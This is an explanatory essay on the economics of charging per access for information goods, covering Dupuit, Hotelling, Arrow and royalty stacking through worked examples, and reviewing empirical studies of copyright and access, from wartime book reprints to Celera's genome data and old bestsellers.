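# Paying for Knowledge by the Access: Fixed Costs, Public Goods and AI

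## What makes information different from ordinary goods?

An information good is a product whose value lies in its content, such as a research report, a news article, a song or a computer program. Such goods tend to cost a lot to produce and very little to copy. One common way to cover the production cost is to charge each reader or user for access. Economists have argued about this practice for decades, and much of the argument goes back to a 1962 paper by the American economist Kenneth Arrow on how markets pay for invention. AI has added new cases to the argument. Companies train models on other people's writing, AI systems fetch web pages while they answer questions, and the answers are themselves information that a company can sell individually.

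Suppose a hydrologist writes a report on the groundwater under a farming valley. The fieldwork and writing cost $6,000, and emailing a copy costs a fraction of a cent. The $6,000 is the fixed cost, the cost of producing the report once, and it stays the same whether one person reads the report or ten thousand do. The marginal cost is the extra cost of serving one more reader, which for this report is close enough to zero to ignore.

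A bakery has a fixed cost too, its oven, but each additional loaf also takes flour and labour. Designs, recipes and other instructions can be used again without any such additional cost. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, a founding paper of modern growth theory, described a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a disk drive, then builds a factory and hires 100 workers to make 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can use the same design. Romer conceded that copying a design is never free, but argued that this makes no difference so long as copying is trivially cheap compared with creating.

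### Rival and excludable

A good is rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and nonrival if it does not. The economist Paul Samuelson illustrated the distinction in a 1955 passage, reprinted in *Social Goods* by the advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International. Two people who share a stock of bread divide the total between them, while two people who watch an outdoor circus each consume the whole show.

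A good is excludable if its supplier can keep out people who do not pay. Excludability depends heavily on law and technology. Anyone with a radio could once listen to a broadcast, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods* notes, but digital broadcasting has made it possible to exclude listeners. Cars are excludable partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves.

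Rivalry and excludability can each occur without the other, but they are easy to confuse because most rival goods are also excludable.

| Good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier keep out people who do not pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Loaf of bread | Yes (rival) | Yes (excludable) |
| Toll road with light traffic | No (nonrival) | Yes (excludable) |
| Paywalled article | No (nonrival) | Yes (excludable) |
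| Published theorem | No (nonrival) | No (not excludable) |
| Fish in the open sea | Yes (rival) | No (not excludable) |

Economists call something a public good only if it is both nonrival and hard to exclude people from, like a theorem. It doesn't matter who produces it. A paywalled article is nonrival but excludable, so it is only partly a public good, and the same is true of most commercial information. A toll road is similar only while traffic is light, because at rush hour each extra car slows the others.

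Samuelson argued in 1958, when American regulators were deciding whether to allow subscription television, that being able to exclude viewers does not make a programme an ordinary private good. A broadcaster could scramble its signal and sell descramblers, but one more family tuning in would still cost nothing. Minasian (1963) quotes this argument at length in *The Case of a Pure Public Good* in order to attack it. A paywall around the groundwater report works like the descrambler. It lets the hydrologist collect money but does not change the cost of an extra reader.

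### Is information always nonrival?

Romer called rivalry "a purely technological attribute", meaning a fact about the good itself. Stern (2024) disputes this in *Intellectual Property and the Myth of Nonrivalry*. Stern starts from the purpose of property rules, which is to settle conflicts over how people may use a resource. Two people can be in conflict over a song or document that both could use at once, because one may want to stop the other from using it. Musicians objected when Donald Trump played their songs at campaign rallies, J.D. Salinger went to court to stop the publication of his letters, and drug companies in Europe have tried to keep their products out of American executions. Some information, such as a cryptographic key, is valuable because few people have it.

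These cases show that such conflicts exist, but not how common they are. Stern grants that there is "clearly much nonrivalry" and that nobody has shown where the balance lies. He does not argue that intellectual property rights are a good thing, or that the law should side with the person who objects. He also excludes objections that are purely about money, so on his account an author who would welcome any reader for a fee does not make the work rival by wanting the fee. In practice the motives can be hard to separate, since a songwriter may charge both to earn a living and to keep the song from being degraded.

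Stern's argument changes the marginal cost, which must now include any harm an extra use does to somebody, as well as the cost of sending the copy. Suppose the groundwater report names the farms with contaminated wells. Each new reader might then harm those farmers, so the low cost of email would no longer be enough to justify free access for everybody. A price chosen to recover the $6,000 would match that harm only by luck. The marginal cost is still about zero when nobody minds an additional reader, which is presumably the normal case for a report that its author wants people to read.

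### Two rules

Deciding whether the report is worth writing requires a measure of its value to readers. The usual measure is willingness to pay, the most a person would pay for access. This measure is rough because it reflects income as well as need. A poor household with a failing well may offer less than a rich one that is only curious. Willingness to pay is even harder to apply when the user is a company training an AI model, because the company may not know how one more document affects the model.

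Suppose 100 potential buyers in the valley could use the report. Twenty well-drilling firms would pay up to $200 each, thirty farmers up to $120, and fifty residents up to $40. Two rules determine what should happen.

The creation rule concerns whether to produce the work at all. Produce it if the users' values add up to at least the fixed cost:

v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ ≥ F

Here v₁ is the first user's willingness to pay, v₂ the second's, and so on, and F is the fixed cost. In the valley the values add up to $4,000 + $3,600 + $2,000 = $9,600, which is well above the $6,000 fixed cost, so the report is worth writing. This is an all-or-nothing version of the Samuelson condition, named after Samuelson's 1954 paper "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". His version covers how much of a good such as national defence to supply, and compares the cost of each further unit with its total value to everybody.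 We add the values because every user enjoys the same unit. For a loaf of bread the sum has only one term, because a loaf that one person has eaten is worth nothing to anyone else. If serving a user costs something, we subtract that cost from the user's value before adding, and leave out anyone for whom the result is negative.

The access rule concerns who may use the work once it exists. Let a person use it if that person's value is at least the marginal cost:

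vᵢ ≥ m

Here vᵢ is the value to person i and m is the marginal cost, including any harm to others. When m is zero, all 100 residents should have the report.

Neither rule can replace the other. Minasian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, complained that by Samuelson's reasoning, free television would be optimal even if the broadcast were one constant beep. That is a fair criticism of relying on the access rule alone, since it applies only to existing works and doesn't determine which works people should make. The beep would fail the creation rule because its total value to viewers would be zero.

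The creation rule is hard to apply because nobody can see the values it depends on. Stern illustrates this with a fireworks show that costs $21 and is worth $15 to Xavier, $10 to Yvonne and $5 to Zadock. Its total value is $30, so the show should go ahead. But when asked to contribute, Xavier may offer $10, hoping the others will cover the rest, Yvonne may offer $5 for the same reason, and Zadock may claim not to care for fireworks. The offers then total only $15, and the show does not happen. Samuelson wrote in 1954 that each person gains by giving "false signals" about how much the good matters to them (quoted in Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind*, 2017).

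Exclusion solves part of this problem. If the organisers can fence off the field, Zadock has to pay something or miss the show, so he cannot free ride, which means enjoying a good while leaving others to pay for it. But the organisers still don't know what the show is worth to each person. Stern attributes free riding to the difficulty of excluding people, and the difficulty of discovering values to many people sharing one unit. A supplier who can exclude people with a fence or a paywall therefore still has to discover what the good is worth to them when setting a price.

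### One price for two rules

Suppose the hydrologist puts the report behind a paywall and sets one price for everybody. The break-even price is the lowest single price at which revenue covers the fixed cost. The table gives the results at four prices. Consumer surplus is the value buyers get beyond what they pay. Deadweight loss is the value nobody gets because the price keeps out users worth serving.

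| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Consumer surplus | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | $0 | $9,600 | $0 |
| $40 | 100 | $4,000 | $5,600 | $0 |
| $120 | 50 | $6,000 | $1,600 | $2,000 |
| $200 | 20 | $4,000 | $0 | $5,600 |

Only a price of $120 covers the cost of the report. At that price the fifty residents go without, although sending them copies would have cost nothing, and neither the hydrologist nor the other readers receive the $2,000 of value the residents would have had. This loss comes from people who value the report at more than its marginal cost but less than its price. A price of $40 is also above the marginal cost, but it causes no loss because nobody in this valley values the report at less than $40. It does, however, leave the hydrologist $2,000 short.

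The same conflict appears whenever the fixed cost is large. For the access rule to hold without exception, the price p has to equal the marginal cost m. For the seller to recover the fixed cost from n buyers, the price has to satisfy

p ≥ m + F/n

and F/n is always more than zero. A larger audience narrows the gap, and a report with a million buyers could sell for a fraction of a cent above the cost of sending it, but the gap does not close. Arrow (1970), in *Political and Economic Evaluation of Social Effects and Externalities*, gave the reason in general terms. A firm can always avoid a loss by not existing. If it does operate, its price must therefore at least equal its average cost, and where costs per unit keep falling as output grows, average cost is higher than marginal cost.

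Sometimes no single price can cover the cost of a good, even when the good is worth more than it costs. In Stern's fireworks example, the most any single price can raise is $20, from selling $10 tickets to Xavier and Yvonne. If the show cost $15, a $5 ticket would cover the cost and admit all three people. If it cost $20, a $10 ticket would cover the cost but exclude Zadock. If it cost $21, no single price would cover the cost, although the show is worth $30 to its audience. A seller who could charge each person close to what the show is worth to them could cover the cost and admit everyone, but people have good reason to keep that value to themselves.

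### The charge and the reward

So far the $120 has been both what a reader pays and what the hydrologist receives. The British historian and politician Thomas Macaulay separated the two in an 1841 speech to the House of Commons, which Stern quotes. He described copyright as "a tax on readers for the purpose of giving a bounty to writers", and added that he would willingly submit to the tax, heavy as it was, because writers needed the bounty.

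The tax on readers is the per-access charge, what a user pays for each use. The bounty to writers is the per-access reward, what a creator receives for each use, whoever supplies the money. An ordinary paywall combines the two, but either can exist without the other. Suppose the valley's water authority pays the hydrologist a reward of $60 per download and readers pay no charge. All 100 people download the report, and the hydrologist gets $6,000. Alternatively, a publisher could pay the hydrologist a flat $6,000 and sell copies at $120, so that there is a charge for each access but no reward tied to it.

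The deadweight loss in the valley comes from charging residents to read the report. The price affects whether they read it, however the hydrologist is paid. The hydrologist's reward affects whether the report gets written and what goes into it. Paying that reward from another source has costs too, since the water authority has to raise its $6,000 somehow, and a tax or a levy on water bills can also discourage people from doing worthwhile things.

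## Why does charging for each access waste value?

The economic argument against access charges began with attempts to measure how useful bridges, roads and canals are to the public. In the 1840s, some engineers added up what people paid to use them. The French civil engineer Jules Dupuit (1844) objected in *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* that a payment shows only the least that a service can be worth to the person paying, who might have been willing to pay far more.

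Dupuit's method for valuing a bridge raises the toll one centime at a time. Each rise stops some people from crossing, and a crossing that stops when the toll reaches 3 centimes must have been worth about 3 centimes to the person making it. Adding up these values gives the total value of the bridge. He imagined a footbridge with 2,080,000 crossings a year when free, worth 102,000 francs in total. A toll of 5 centimes stops 1,310,000 of those crossings. The toll collector receives 38,500 francs, the people who still cross get 27,500 francs of value beyond what they pay, and the remaining 36,000 francs of value is lost.

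His figures also give the results for other tolls.

| Toll (centimes) | Crossings | Revenue (francs) | Value lost (francs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,080,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,196,000 | 35,880 | 16,980 |
| 4 | 968,000 | 38,720 | 26,100 |
| 5 | 770,000 | 38,500 | 36,000 |
| 6 | 600,000 | 36,000 | 46,200 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 102,000 |

A toll of 6 centimes raises almost the same money as a toll of 3 centimes but destroys nearly three times as much value. Dupuit pointed out that a toll can raise any sum below the maximum at either of two rates, and that the lower rate may do far less harm. The revenue from a charge is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does.

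Dupuit's example of the loss was the Pont des Arts in Paris, which charged 5 centimes to cross. People who valued the crossing at 4 centimes or less walked round by the Pont Neuf instead, and nobody gained from their detour. He compared this loss to "the useless friction of mechanics". The toll revenue was not part of the loss, because it only moved from the walkers to the owner of the bridge.

The loss also grows faster than the toll. Doubling a small toll roughly doubles both the number of crossings it stops and their average value, so the loss is about four times as large. Dupuit concluded that the loss is proportional to the square of the charge.

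Dupuit wanted a toll that covered upkeep and the interest on construction costs while losing as little value as possible. One way was to charge different groups different amounts. French bridges charged a heavy cart less than a sprung carriage, although the cart did more damage to the roadway, because a higher charge would only have kept the poorer traveller from crossing. *Consumer surplus and pricing of transport infrastructures* (Bonnafous and Crozet, 2018) also traces to Dupuit the argument that, although a free bridge produces the most value, a toll can make sense when public money is scarce.

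### Hotelling's proposal

In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938), the Columbia University economist Harold Hotelling built on Dupuit's measurement to argue that society does best when everything sells at its marginal cost. He proposed paying the fixed costs of railways, waterworks and power plants with taxes on incomes, inheritances and the site value of land. He preferred these to sales taxes, which, like Dupuit's toll, raise prices and turn buyers away.

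Hotelling (1939), in *The Relation of Prices to Marginal Costs in an Optimum System*, wrote that his result had "revolutionary implications" and that society should "cut rates drastically". The result contradicted the ordinary view that each industry should cover its own costs ("every tub must stand on its own bottom"). Hotelling called the toll bridges that had recently come back around New York "inefficient reversions".

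Hotelling credited the idea of selling at marginal cost to Dupuit. Duffy (2004), in *The Marginal Cost Controversy in Intellectual Property*, notes that this was a mistake. Dupuit wanted a toll high enough to pay for the bridge. He and Hotelling agreed about the loss but not about the remedy. Hotelling's remedy started a dispute that lasted until about 1950. The British economist Ronald Coase replied that the subsidies would cause losses of their own. Frischmann and Hogendorn (2015), in *Retrospectives*, a history of the dispute, consider the underlying questions hard to resolve because the answer can depend on the details of each industry.

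Hotelling's argument applies better to information than to railways, because information doesn't fill up or wear out with use the way trains and tracks do. Duffy treats intellectual property as a special case of natural monopoly, a market in which average cost keeps falling as output grows, so one supplier can serve it most cheaply.

### Arrow's argument about information

Arrow (1962) concluded in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that competitive markets would produce too little knowledge and make too little use of what they did produce.

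He argued that existing information should be free to everybody if passing it on costs nothing (the access rule). But an owner who can charge for it has an incentive to do so.

An owner without legal protection will find it hard to charge for each access. The first buyer of the groundwater report can copy it for the rest of the valley at almost no cost, and the hydrologist then has nothing more to sell. The only alternative is to keep the findings secret and use them alone. Arrow thought this would be inefficient for society and might not help the owner much either, since other people may be able to make better use of the information.

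Patents and copyrights let the owner sell without losing control. But Arrow argued that they pay for invention only by restricting use, so that information goes underused "precisely to the extent" that this way of paying succeeds. "Precisely" is too strong, since in the valley a price of $40 raised $4,000 and turned nobody away. Still, once an owner who charges everybody the same price sets it above what the least interested users would pay, the owner can usually raise more money only by excluding more people.

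Arrow then wrote that an ideal socialist economy would avoid this problem because the inventor's reward would be "completely separated from any charge to the users". He added in a footnote that, according to two RAND researchers, the Soviet Union already worked this way. Arrow himself proposed that the government, or some other body that does not depend on profit, pay for research. He noted that universities, governments and private individuals already financed most basic research.

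The argument applies differently to existing works and new ones. Arrow observed that when information is hard to own, existing works are distributed better because people get them free, but fewer people can earn a living by producing new ones. Abolishing every access charge would make the best use of existing reports, but without another source of money, fewer new reports would be produced.

### The buyer's problem

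Arrow identified a second reason why people buy too little information. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay for it. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox. The hydrologist cannot prove to a farmer that the report is useful by telling him the well is contaminated, because that is what he would be paying to learn.

Buyers may rely on averages because they can't tell in advance what an item is worth to them. Suppose that reports of a certain kind are worth $100 on average, but one report is worth $200 to one farmer and nothing to another, and neither knows this. At $120 neither buys it, and the first farmer misses a report worth $200. At $80 both buy it, and the second farmer spends $80 on a useless report. Charging for each access makes the problem worse because readers must guess again for every item, whereas with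 free access a wrong guess wastes only their time.

Arrow himself stated that the paradox disappears if the seller keeps control over how people use the information after seeing it. An inventor with a patent can publish a full description of a machine and still charge anyone who builds it. The problem is greatest for facts and advice, which people can act on without leaving any trace.

### Charges on information that goes into other products

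Information is also one of the main inputs for producing more information. Arrow's example was a researcher who discovers that a certain metal resists heat. A second researcher may use that discovery to test related metals, and manufacturers may use the results of both. It is hard to say what each of them owes. A finding's value for further research is also harder to predict than its value in making a product, so Arrow expected a price to discourage research even more than production. He concluded that markets would neglect basic research most of all.

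Charging per use also causes a loss in the market for the final product. Suppose an inventor cuts the cost of making a pump from $10 to $8. Arrow showed that, unless the saving is very large, an inventor licensing a competitive industry would charge manufacturers a royalty equal to the whole saving, here $2 per pump. The price of a pump therefore stays at $10. A farmer who would pay $9 goes without one, although it would now cost only $8 to make. The royalty turns the inventor's fixed cost into a marginal cost for every manufacturer, which a single payment for the right to use the process would not do.

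Arrow admitted that a funder outside the market would have trouble deciding how much to spend and making sure researchers spent it well. The American economist Harold Demsetz later objected that Arrow had compared real markets with an ideal that no institution could achieve.

### A thousand readers

Arrow did not quantify the underuse, but a simple example shows how large it can be. Suppose a report has 1,000 potential readers, who value it at amounts spread evenly from $0 to $10, and sending it to them costs nothing. The average value is $5, so free access produces $5,000 of value.

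At a price of p dollars, 100p readers stay away because the report is worth less than p to them. Each would have got p/2 of value on average. So:

readers = 1,000 − 100p

revenue = p × (1,000 − 100p)

lost value = 100p × p/2 = 50p²

The last line is Dupuit's square rule, which holds exactly when values spread evenly.

| Price | Readers | Revenue | Value readers keep after paying | Lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
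| $0 | 1,000 | $0 | $5,000 | $0 |
| $1 | 900 | $900 | $4,050 | $50 |
| $2.76 | 724 | $2,000 | $2,618 | $382 |
| $5 | 500 | $2,500 | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| $7.24 | 276 | $2,000 | $382 | $2,618 |

A seller who wants the most profit charges $5, halfway between zero and the highest value, so half the readers go without the report and a quarter of its value is lost.

If the report costs $2,000 to write, the seller can cover that at a lower price. Setting p × (1,000 − 100p) equal to 2,000 gives p = 5 − √5, or about $2.76. At this price, about 724 people read the report and the charge wastes about $382. A price of $7.24 also raises $2,000 but wastes almost seven times as much.

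Now suppose the report costs $3,000 to produce. No single price can raise more than $2,500, so a seller who depends on sales will not produce it, even though it is worth $5,000 to its readers. Society forgoes $2,000, the difference between the report's value and its cost. Making the report free would not solve this unless the $3,000 came from another source.

A tax that replaces the $2,000 from readers is an improvement only if collecting it wastes less than $382, or about 19 cents per dollar. A partial subsidy can be an improvement even if raising the money wastes more than that per dollar, because the last dollars raised from readers are the most wasteful. At a price of around $2.76, raising one more dollar from readers wastes about 62 cents.

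The even spread of values is an assumption. Dupuit thought most goods have more and more potential buyers at each lower price, and he compared society to a pile of cannonballs that widens towards the bottom. Under that pattern a charge turns away more people, but they lose less on average. The total loss is then at most half the price times the number of people turned away.

### What "near-zero marginal value" can mean

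Arrow's argument for free distribution depends on the marginal cost of access being close to zero. Readers can easily confuse this with the claim that the marginal value of access is close to zero, which can mean three different things.

The last reader admitted by free access may gain little, as in the example. Cutting the price from $5 to $4 brings in 100 readers who get a total of about $450 of value, while cutting it from $1 to nothing brings in another 100 who get only $50. So a very small charge does little harm, as long as paying it takes no effort. But the report is still worth $5,000 in total, and a $5 charge still shuts out people who would have got nearly $5 each.

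A repeat access may also teach the reader nothing new, as when someone looks up the depth of a water table they already know. Arrow similarly argued that a firm's use of a production method need not depend on how much it produces. A reader who has to pay for every visit will save a copy or take notes, which takes some effort and earns the seller nothing.

Repeat uses can have value, since people may want to hear a song many times. Dupuit described a household that buys one unit of water when the price is 50 francs. As the price falls, it buys more to scrub the house, then to water the garden, and at 1 franc to keep a fountain running. Each use is worth less than the one before, but is still worth having if its value exceeds the cost of supplying the water. A charge per unit discourages the later uses, while a flat annual fee does not.

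The phrase has a third meaning when it refers to works instead of readers. If five reports on the same valley already agree, a sixth adds little to what people there know about their water. Economists would say that its marginal contribution, the difference made by adding or removing that one report, is small. Under the creation rule, this is a reason not to spend another $6,000 on a sixth report, but it is no reason to charge for reading the first five. The reports are still valuable as a group, because people in the valley would lose a great deal without the whole group, even though they would lose little without any one report.

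### When one use needs several owners

In the examples so far, each reader needs one work from one owner. But a documentary film may use clips, songs and photographs that belong to many people, and a phone may use thousands of patented inventions. If every owner charges per use, the charges add up. Lemley and Shapiro (2007), in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking*, call this royalty stacking.

The theory goes back to the French economist Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 considered brass makers who had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. Shapiro (2001), in *Navigating the Patent Thicket*, explains that brass costs more than it would if one company sold both metals, and that the two monopolists together earn less than that company would.

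The reasoning is easiest to follow with units chosen so that the highest value any user has is 1 and the number of potential users is also 1. If P is the total price, the share of people who use the product is 1 − P. There are n owners, each with one piece that every user needs, and supplying a piece costs nothing. Owner i sets a price pᵢ, and the other owners' prices add up to R. Owner i's revenue is

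pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ − R)

and it is highest when

1 − 2pᵢ − R = 0

Since all the owners are in the same position, they all charge the same price p, so R = (n − 1)p. Substituting this gives 1 − 2p − (n − 1)p = 0, and therefore

p = 1/(n + 1)

With n separate owners, the total price is n/(n + 1), and the share of people who use the product is 1/(n + 1). A single owner of all the pieces would charge 1/2, and half the people would use it. Separate ownership therefore reduces use to 2/(n + 1) of the single-owner level, as Lemley and Shapiro report. With three owners, use falls by half.

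In the example of the report, each of the 1,000 readers needs permission from several owners, for instance of its maps, data and text.

| Separate owners | Price each charges | Total price | Readers | Owners' combined revenue | Lost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | 500 | $2,500 | $1,250 |
| 2 | $3.33 | $6.67 | 333 | $2,222 | $2,222 |
| 3 | $2.50 | $7.50 | 250 | $1,875 | $2,813 |
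| 10 | $0.91 | $9.09 | 91 | $826 | $4,132 |
| 100 | $0.10 | $9.90 | 10 | $98 | $4,901 |

With 100 owners, each charges about 10 cents, so the total price is $9.90 and nearly all the readers give up. Each owner receives about $1. If the owners had agreed on a total price of $5, each would have received $25.

They end up here because each owner ignores how raising its price affects the others. Suppose two owners each charge $2.50 and have 500 readers. If one raises its price to $2.60, and both lose ten readers as a result, its revenue rises from $1,250 to $1,274, but the other's falls from $1,250 to $1,225. The owner who raised the price gains $24, but the two together lose $1.

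The result depends on the reader needing every piece. If the film-maker can replace one song with another, the two songwriters compete and their prices fall, as Shapiro points out. It also depends on the owners charging for each use. A flat fee for each piece would not raise the cost of serving one more viewer, but many flat fees could still prevent the film from being made.

### Why owners do not simply agree on one price

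The usual remedy is a pool, in which the owners license all the pieces together at one price and share the money. American aircraft companies formed one in 1917 for the patents needed to build aeroplanes. Owners don't always form a pool, even though it can both raise their income and lower the price.

The report shows why owners may not stay in a pool. Three owners in a pool charge $5 in total and receive $833 each. If one leaves, the pool and the leaver each charge $3.33 and collect $1,111. The leaver keeps all of that, while the two remaining members get $556 each. They would then do better to separate too, because three independent owners get $625 each. That leaves all three with less than the $833 they each received in the pool.

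An owner has a reason to leave the pool if they expect it to survive, but to stay if they expect it to collapse in this way. Lemley and Shapiro make the same point about patents. They cite a study of nine pools by Anne Layne-Farrar and Josh Lerner, which found that as many as one-half to two-thirds of eligible owners had stayed out of some pools.

The evidence on how often royalty stacking does serious harm is mixed. Lemley and Shapiro point to the thousands of patents that owners declared essential for third-generation mobile phones, but they concede that the precise extent of the problem is unclear. Apple, Cisco, Intel, Micron, Microsoft and SAP, which other patent owners may ask for royalties, funded their research. Lemley and Shapiro also cite a study by John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen that found no clear evidence of patents on research tools holding back basic biomedical research.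 This was largely because scientists ignored the patents, so the study offers little evidence of what would happen if everyone paid.

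## How much use is lost in practice when access is charged for?

The thousand-reader example assumed how much each reader would pay. Real losses are harder to measure because free and paid works usually differ in other ways. Scientists may post their best papers online, and those papers would attract more citations at any price. So economists look for cases where a work's price or legal status changed for reasons unrelated to its quality, such as a war or a lapsed copyright.

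These studies can measure how much use a charge or an exclusive right prevents. Because the works already existed when the change came, the studies give no evidence on whether anyone would have produced them without the prospect of charging.

### A wartime price cut

In 1942 the United States began seizing German-owned copyrights and letting American publishers reprint German science books. Publishers bid for licences that lasted six months and could not be extended, so each faced the threat of a rival edition. Prices fell by 25 percent on average. The price of one three-volume handbook of biological methods fell from $128 to $84.50.

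Biasi and Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, used citations to find out whether scientists then made more use of the books. They compared citations by authors writing in English with citations by authors writing in other languages, who gained little from American reprints. English-language science grew quickly after the war, so they also compared the German books with Swiss ones, whose copyrights the United States left alone because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons, they estimated that a reprinted book gained an extra 0.202 English-language citations a year, an increase of 67 percent, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021).

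The gains came largely from places that could not have afforded the originals. In a 2018 draft, Biasi and Moser found that by 1956 both rich and poor libraries held the reprints, while the Swiss books were still concentrated at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most among scientists within 25 miles of a library with a reprint. Each 10 percent cut in price was associated with roughly 40 percent more citations. Mathematicians benefited more than chemists, who need laboratories as well as books.

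The price of a book is a charge per copy, and a library that pays it once can lend the book to every scientist nearby. That probably helps explain why a modest price cut increased use so much. These figures therefore do not show what a 25 percent cut in a charge per reading would do.

The study's main weakness is that the programme changed more than the price. The State Department had banned money transfers to Germany, and American libraries were buying German books through neutral countries, so the reprints also made some books easier to find. Publishers may have bid for titles that American scientists were about to need anyway. Citations rose more for books with larger price cuts, which suggests that price mattered, but the 67 percent rise may partly reflect these other effects. The study does not show whether German authors would have written the books without copyright. On that question,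 Biasi and Moser cite a study by Moser and Michela Giorcelli, which found that basic copyright protection increased the number and quality of new Italian operas.

Removing a price altogether does not always increase citations. Biasi and Moser describe a trial in which Davis and colleagues made randomly chosen articles free in 11 journals of the American Physiological Society. Scientists downloaded the free articles more often but did not cite them more over the next 12 months. Biasi and Moser think a year may be too short to detect an effect. Another possibility is that the people who write physiology papers already had access through their universities, and the additional readers do not publish.

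### Paying for permission

Between 2001 and 2003 the company Celera sold access to its draft of the human genome, while the public Human Genome Project was sequencing the same genes and releasing them free. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year, and universities paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Academics could look at the data free for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. It was common knowledge that all the genes would be free by 2003.

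*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared the 1,682 genes that only Celera had sequenced with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications about their effects on health and other traits, and the others had 2.1. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3 percent of the Celera genes and 5.4 percent of the others.

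Some of this gap existed before Celera charged for access, because the public project had given priority to genes of known medical importance and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore ran two further tests. One followed the same genes before and after they became free. The other compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003, since earlier research on a gene did not predict its group. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new publications each year, but scientists still knew less about the 2003 group several years later. That difference was statistically significant only in some years. Overall, Williams estimated that Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent.

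The subscription fee cannot fully explain the loss, because academics could use the data without paying it. Williams attributes the loss to the difficulty of agreeing on licences. Celera usually negotiated after a developer had spent money on a test, which weakened the developer's bargaining position. Celera also did not know what each test had cost to develop, so the two sides could easily disagree about a fair fee.

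The overall loss may be smaller than the loss on Celera's genes for two reasons. Scientists put off by Celera's terms may have studied other genes instead. The public project also moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera began competing with it, and many observers credited the competition for the change. Williams did not measure this effect. If Celera's entry sped up the sequencing of the whole genome by a year or two, medicine may have gained from that entry even though Celera's contracts held back work on particular genes.

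Exclusive rights can also reduce reuse even when reading is free. *Baseball Digest* accidentally failed to renew the copyright on its issues from before 1964. In December 2008 Google Books put every issue online, free to read, but people could copy freely only from the pre-1964 issues. Nagaraj (2017), in *Does Copyright Affect Reuse?*, counted how often Wikipedia cited the issues from each year. By 2012, each out-of-copyright year of the magazine had about 21 citations on average, compared with about 10 for each copyrighted year. Issues from 1963 gained 51 citations after going online, while issues from 1964 gained 17.

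Images account for nearly all of the difference in citations. A year of out-of-copyright issues had 10 image citations on average, compared with 0.1 for a copyrighted year, while text citations were almost the same (10.95 and 10.24). Wikipedia editors can restate the facts in a copyrighted article in their own words, but they cannot do this with a photograph. Pages affected by copyright also gained 20 percent less traffic, and the effect was largest for the pages of less famous players.

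Nagaraj's main estimate is a 135 percent increase in citations to the out-of-copyright issues. The figure is so large partly because he measured the increase against an average that includes the years before 2009, when Wikipedia hardly cited the magazine. He recommends a second estimate, about 32 percent, to readers who want a more conservative figure. The evidence comes from one magazine and one website, and much of the effect appeared only around 2011, when some very active editors discovered the free pictures.

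### Old books

After the US Congress extended copyright in 1998, anybody could print a novel from 1922, but novels from 1923 onwards could stay in copyright until at least the end of 2018. In 2013 Amazon offered three times as many books from the 1850s as from the 1950s, according to research by the law professor Paul Heald reported in Fortune (Mitchell 2013, *Copyright actually keeps many books off the market, study says*).

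Reimers (2019), in *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, concluded that the 1998 copyright extension cost readers much more than it earned for copyright owners, leaving aside any effect on new writing. She studied the ten bestselling novels of each year from 1910 to 1936. The copyrighted titles had 26 fewer editions in 2013 than similar titles out of copyright, with a price gap of about 27 percent (American Economic Association, *Lengthy copyrights and orphaned books*, 2019). Most of the gain from a shorter term would come from orphan works, forgotten books whose owners nobody can identify. For blockbusters, however, owners gained more from copyright than readers lost.

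The number of editions can be a poor guide to use, because small firms can list thousands of old titles and print a copy only when somebody orders one. *Have We Misunderstood Copyright's Consequences?* (Liebowitz, 2023) found that 311 of 774 listed editions of former bestsellers sold no copies in 13 years. It compared titles by sales instead, using records from retailers that cover about 85 percent of the American market for printed books. In 2004 the average copyrighted title sold 8,799 copies and the average title out of copyright sold 2,320, although the copyrighted editions cost 16 percent more. The table shows how many times as many copies the copyrighted titles sold.

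| Year | Average title | Median title |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.8 | 23.7 |
| 2008 | 3.1 | 7.4 |
| 2012 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| 2016 | 3.2 | 5.1 |

Liebowitz thinks the most likely reason is that copyright owners invest more in their books. A publisher with the exclusive right to a novel keeps all the return from getting it into bookshops and onto reading lists, while a publisher of an out-of-copyright novel shares that return with rival editions and so has less reason to spend the money. But Liebowitz did not measure what publishers spent.

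Reimers attributed the higher sales of copyrighted books to free digital copies, which compete with printed copies of books out of copyright. Liebowitz replied that few people read digital books in 2004, when the sales gap was already large, and that the gap did not widen after e-readers became common. This is a good argument that free downloads were not the main cause. But his data do not show how much people read, because they leave out free downloads, library loans and second-hand copies, so copyright could increase sales of new printed copies while reducing the number of readers.

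The copyrighted titles are also newer, and newer novels may appeal more to modern readers. Liebowitz found little sign that sales rise with publication date within either group. But the fourfold gap in average sales depends on a few very popular books. Among titles published within six years of the 1923 cutoff, those out of copyright sold more copies on average. The copyrighted titles in that range sold more only when sales are measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives less weight to the biggest sellers.

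Reimers's price result is also in doubt. In a 2013 draft, Reimers found that copyright raised prices only for e-books. A later comment on her published article, also titled *Copyright and Generic Entry in Book Publishing*, reran her model with corrected data. According to the comment, she had undercounted sales of the most popular titles and overstated free downloads. After the corrections, copyright increased total welfare, and the price difference was small and statistically insignificant when the comparison excluded used books. The evidence that copyright keeps people from old bestsellers is therefore weak. It is stronger for forgotten books, which may have no publisher.

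### Recorded music

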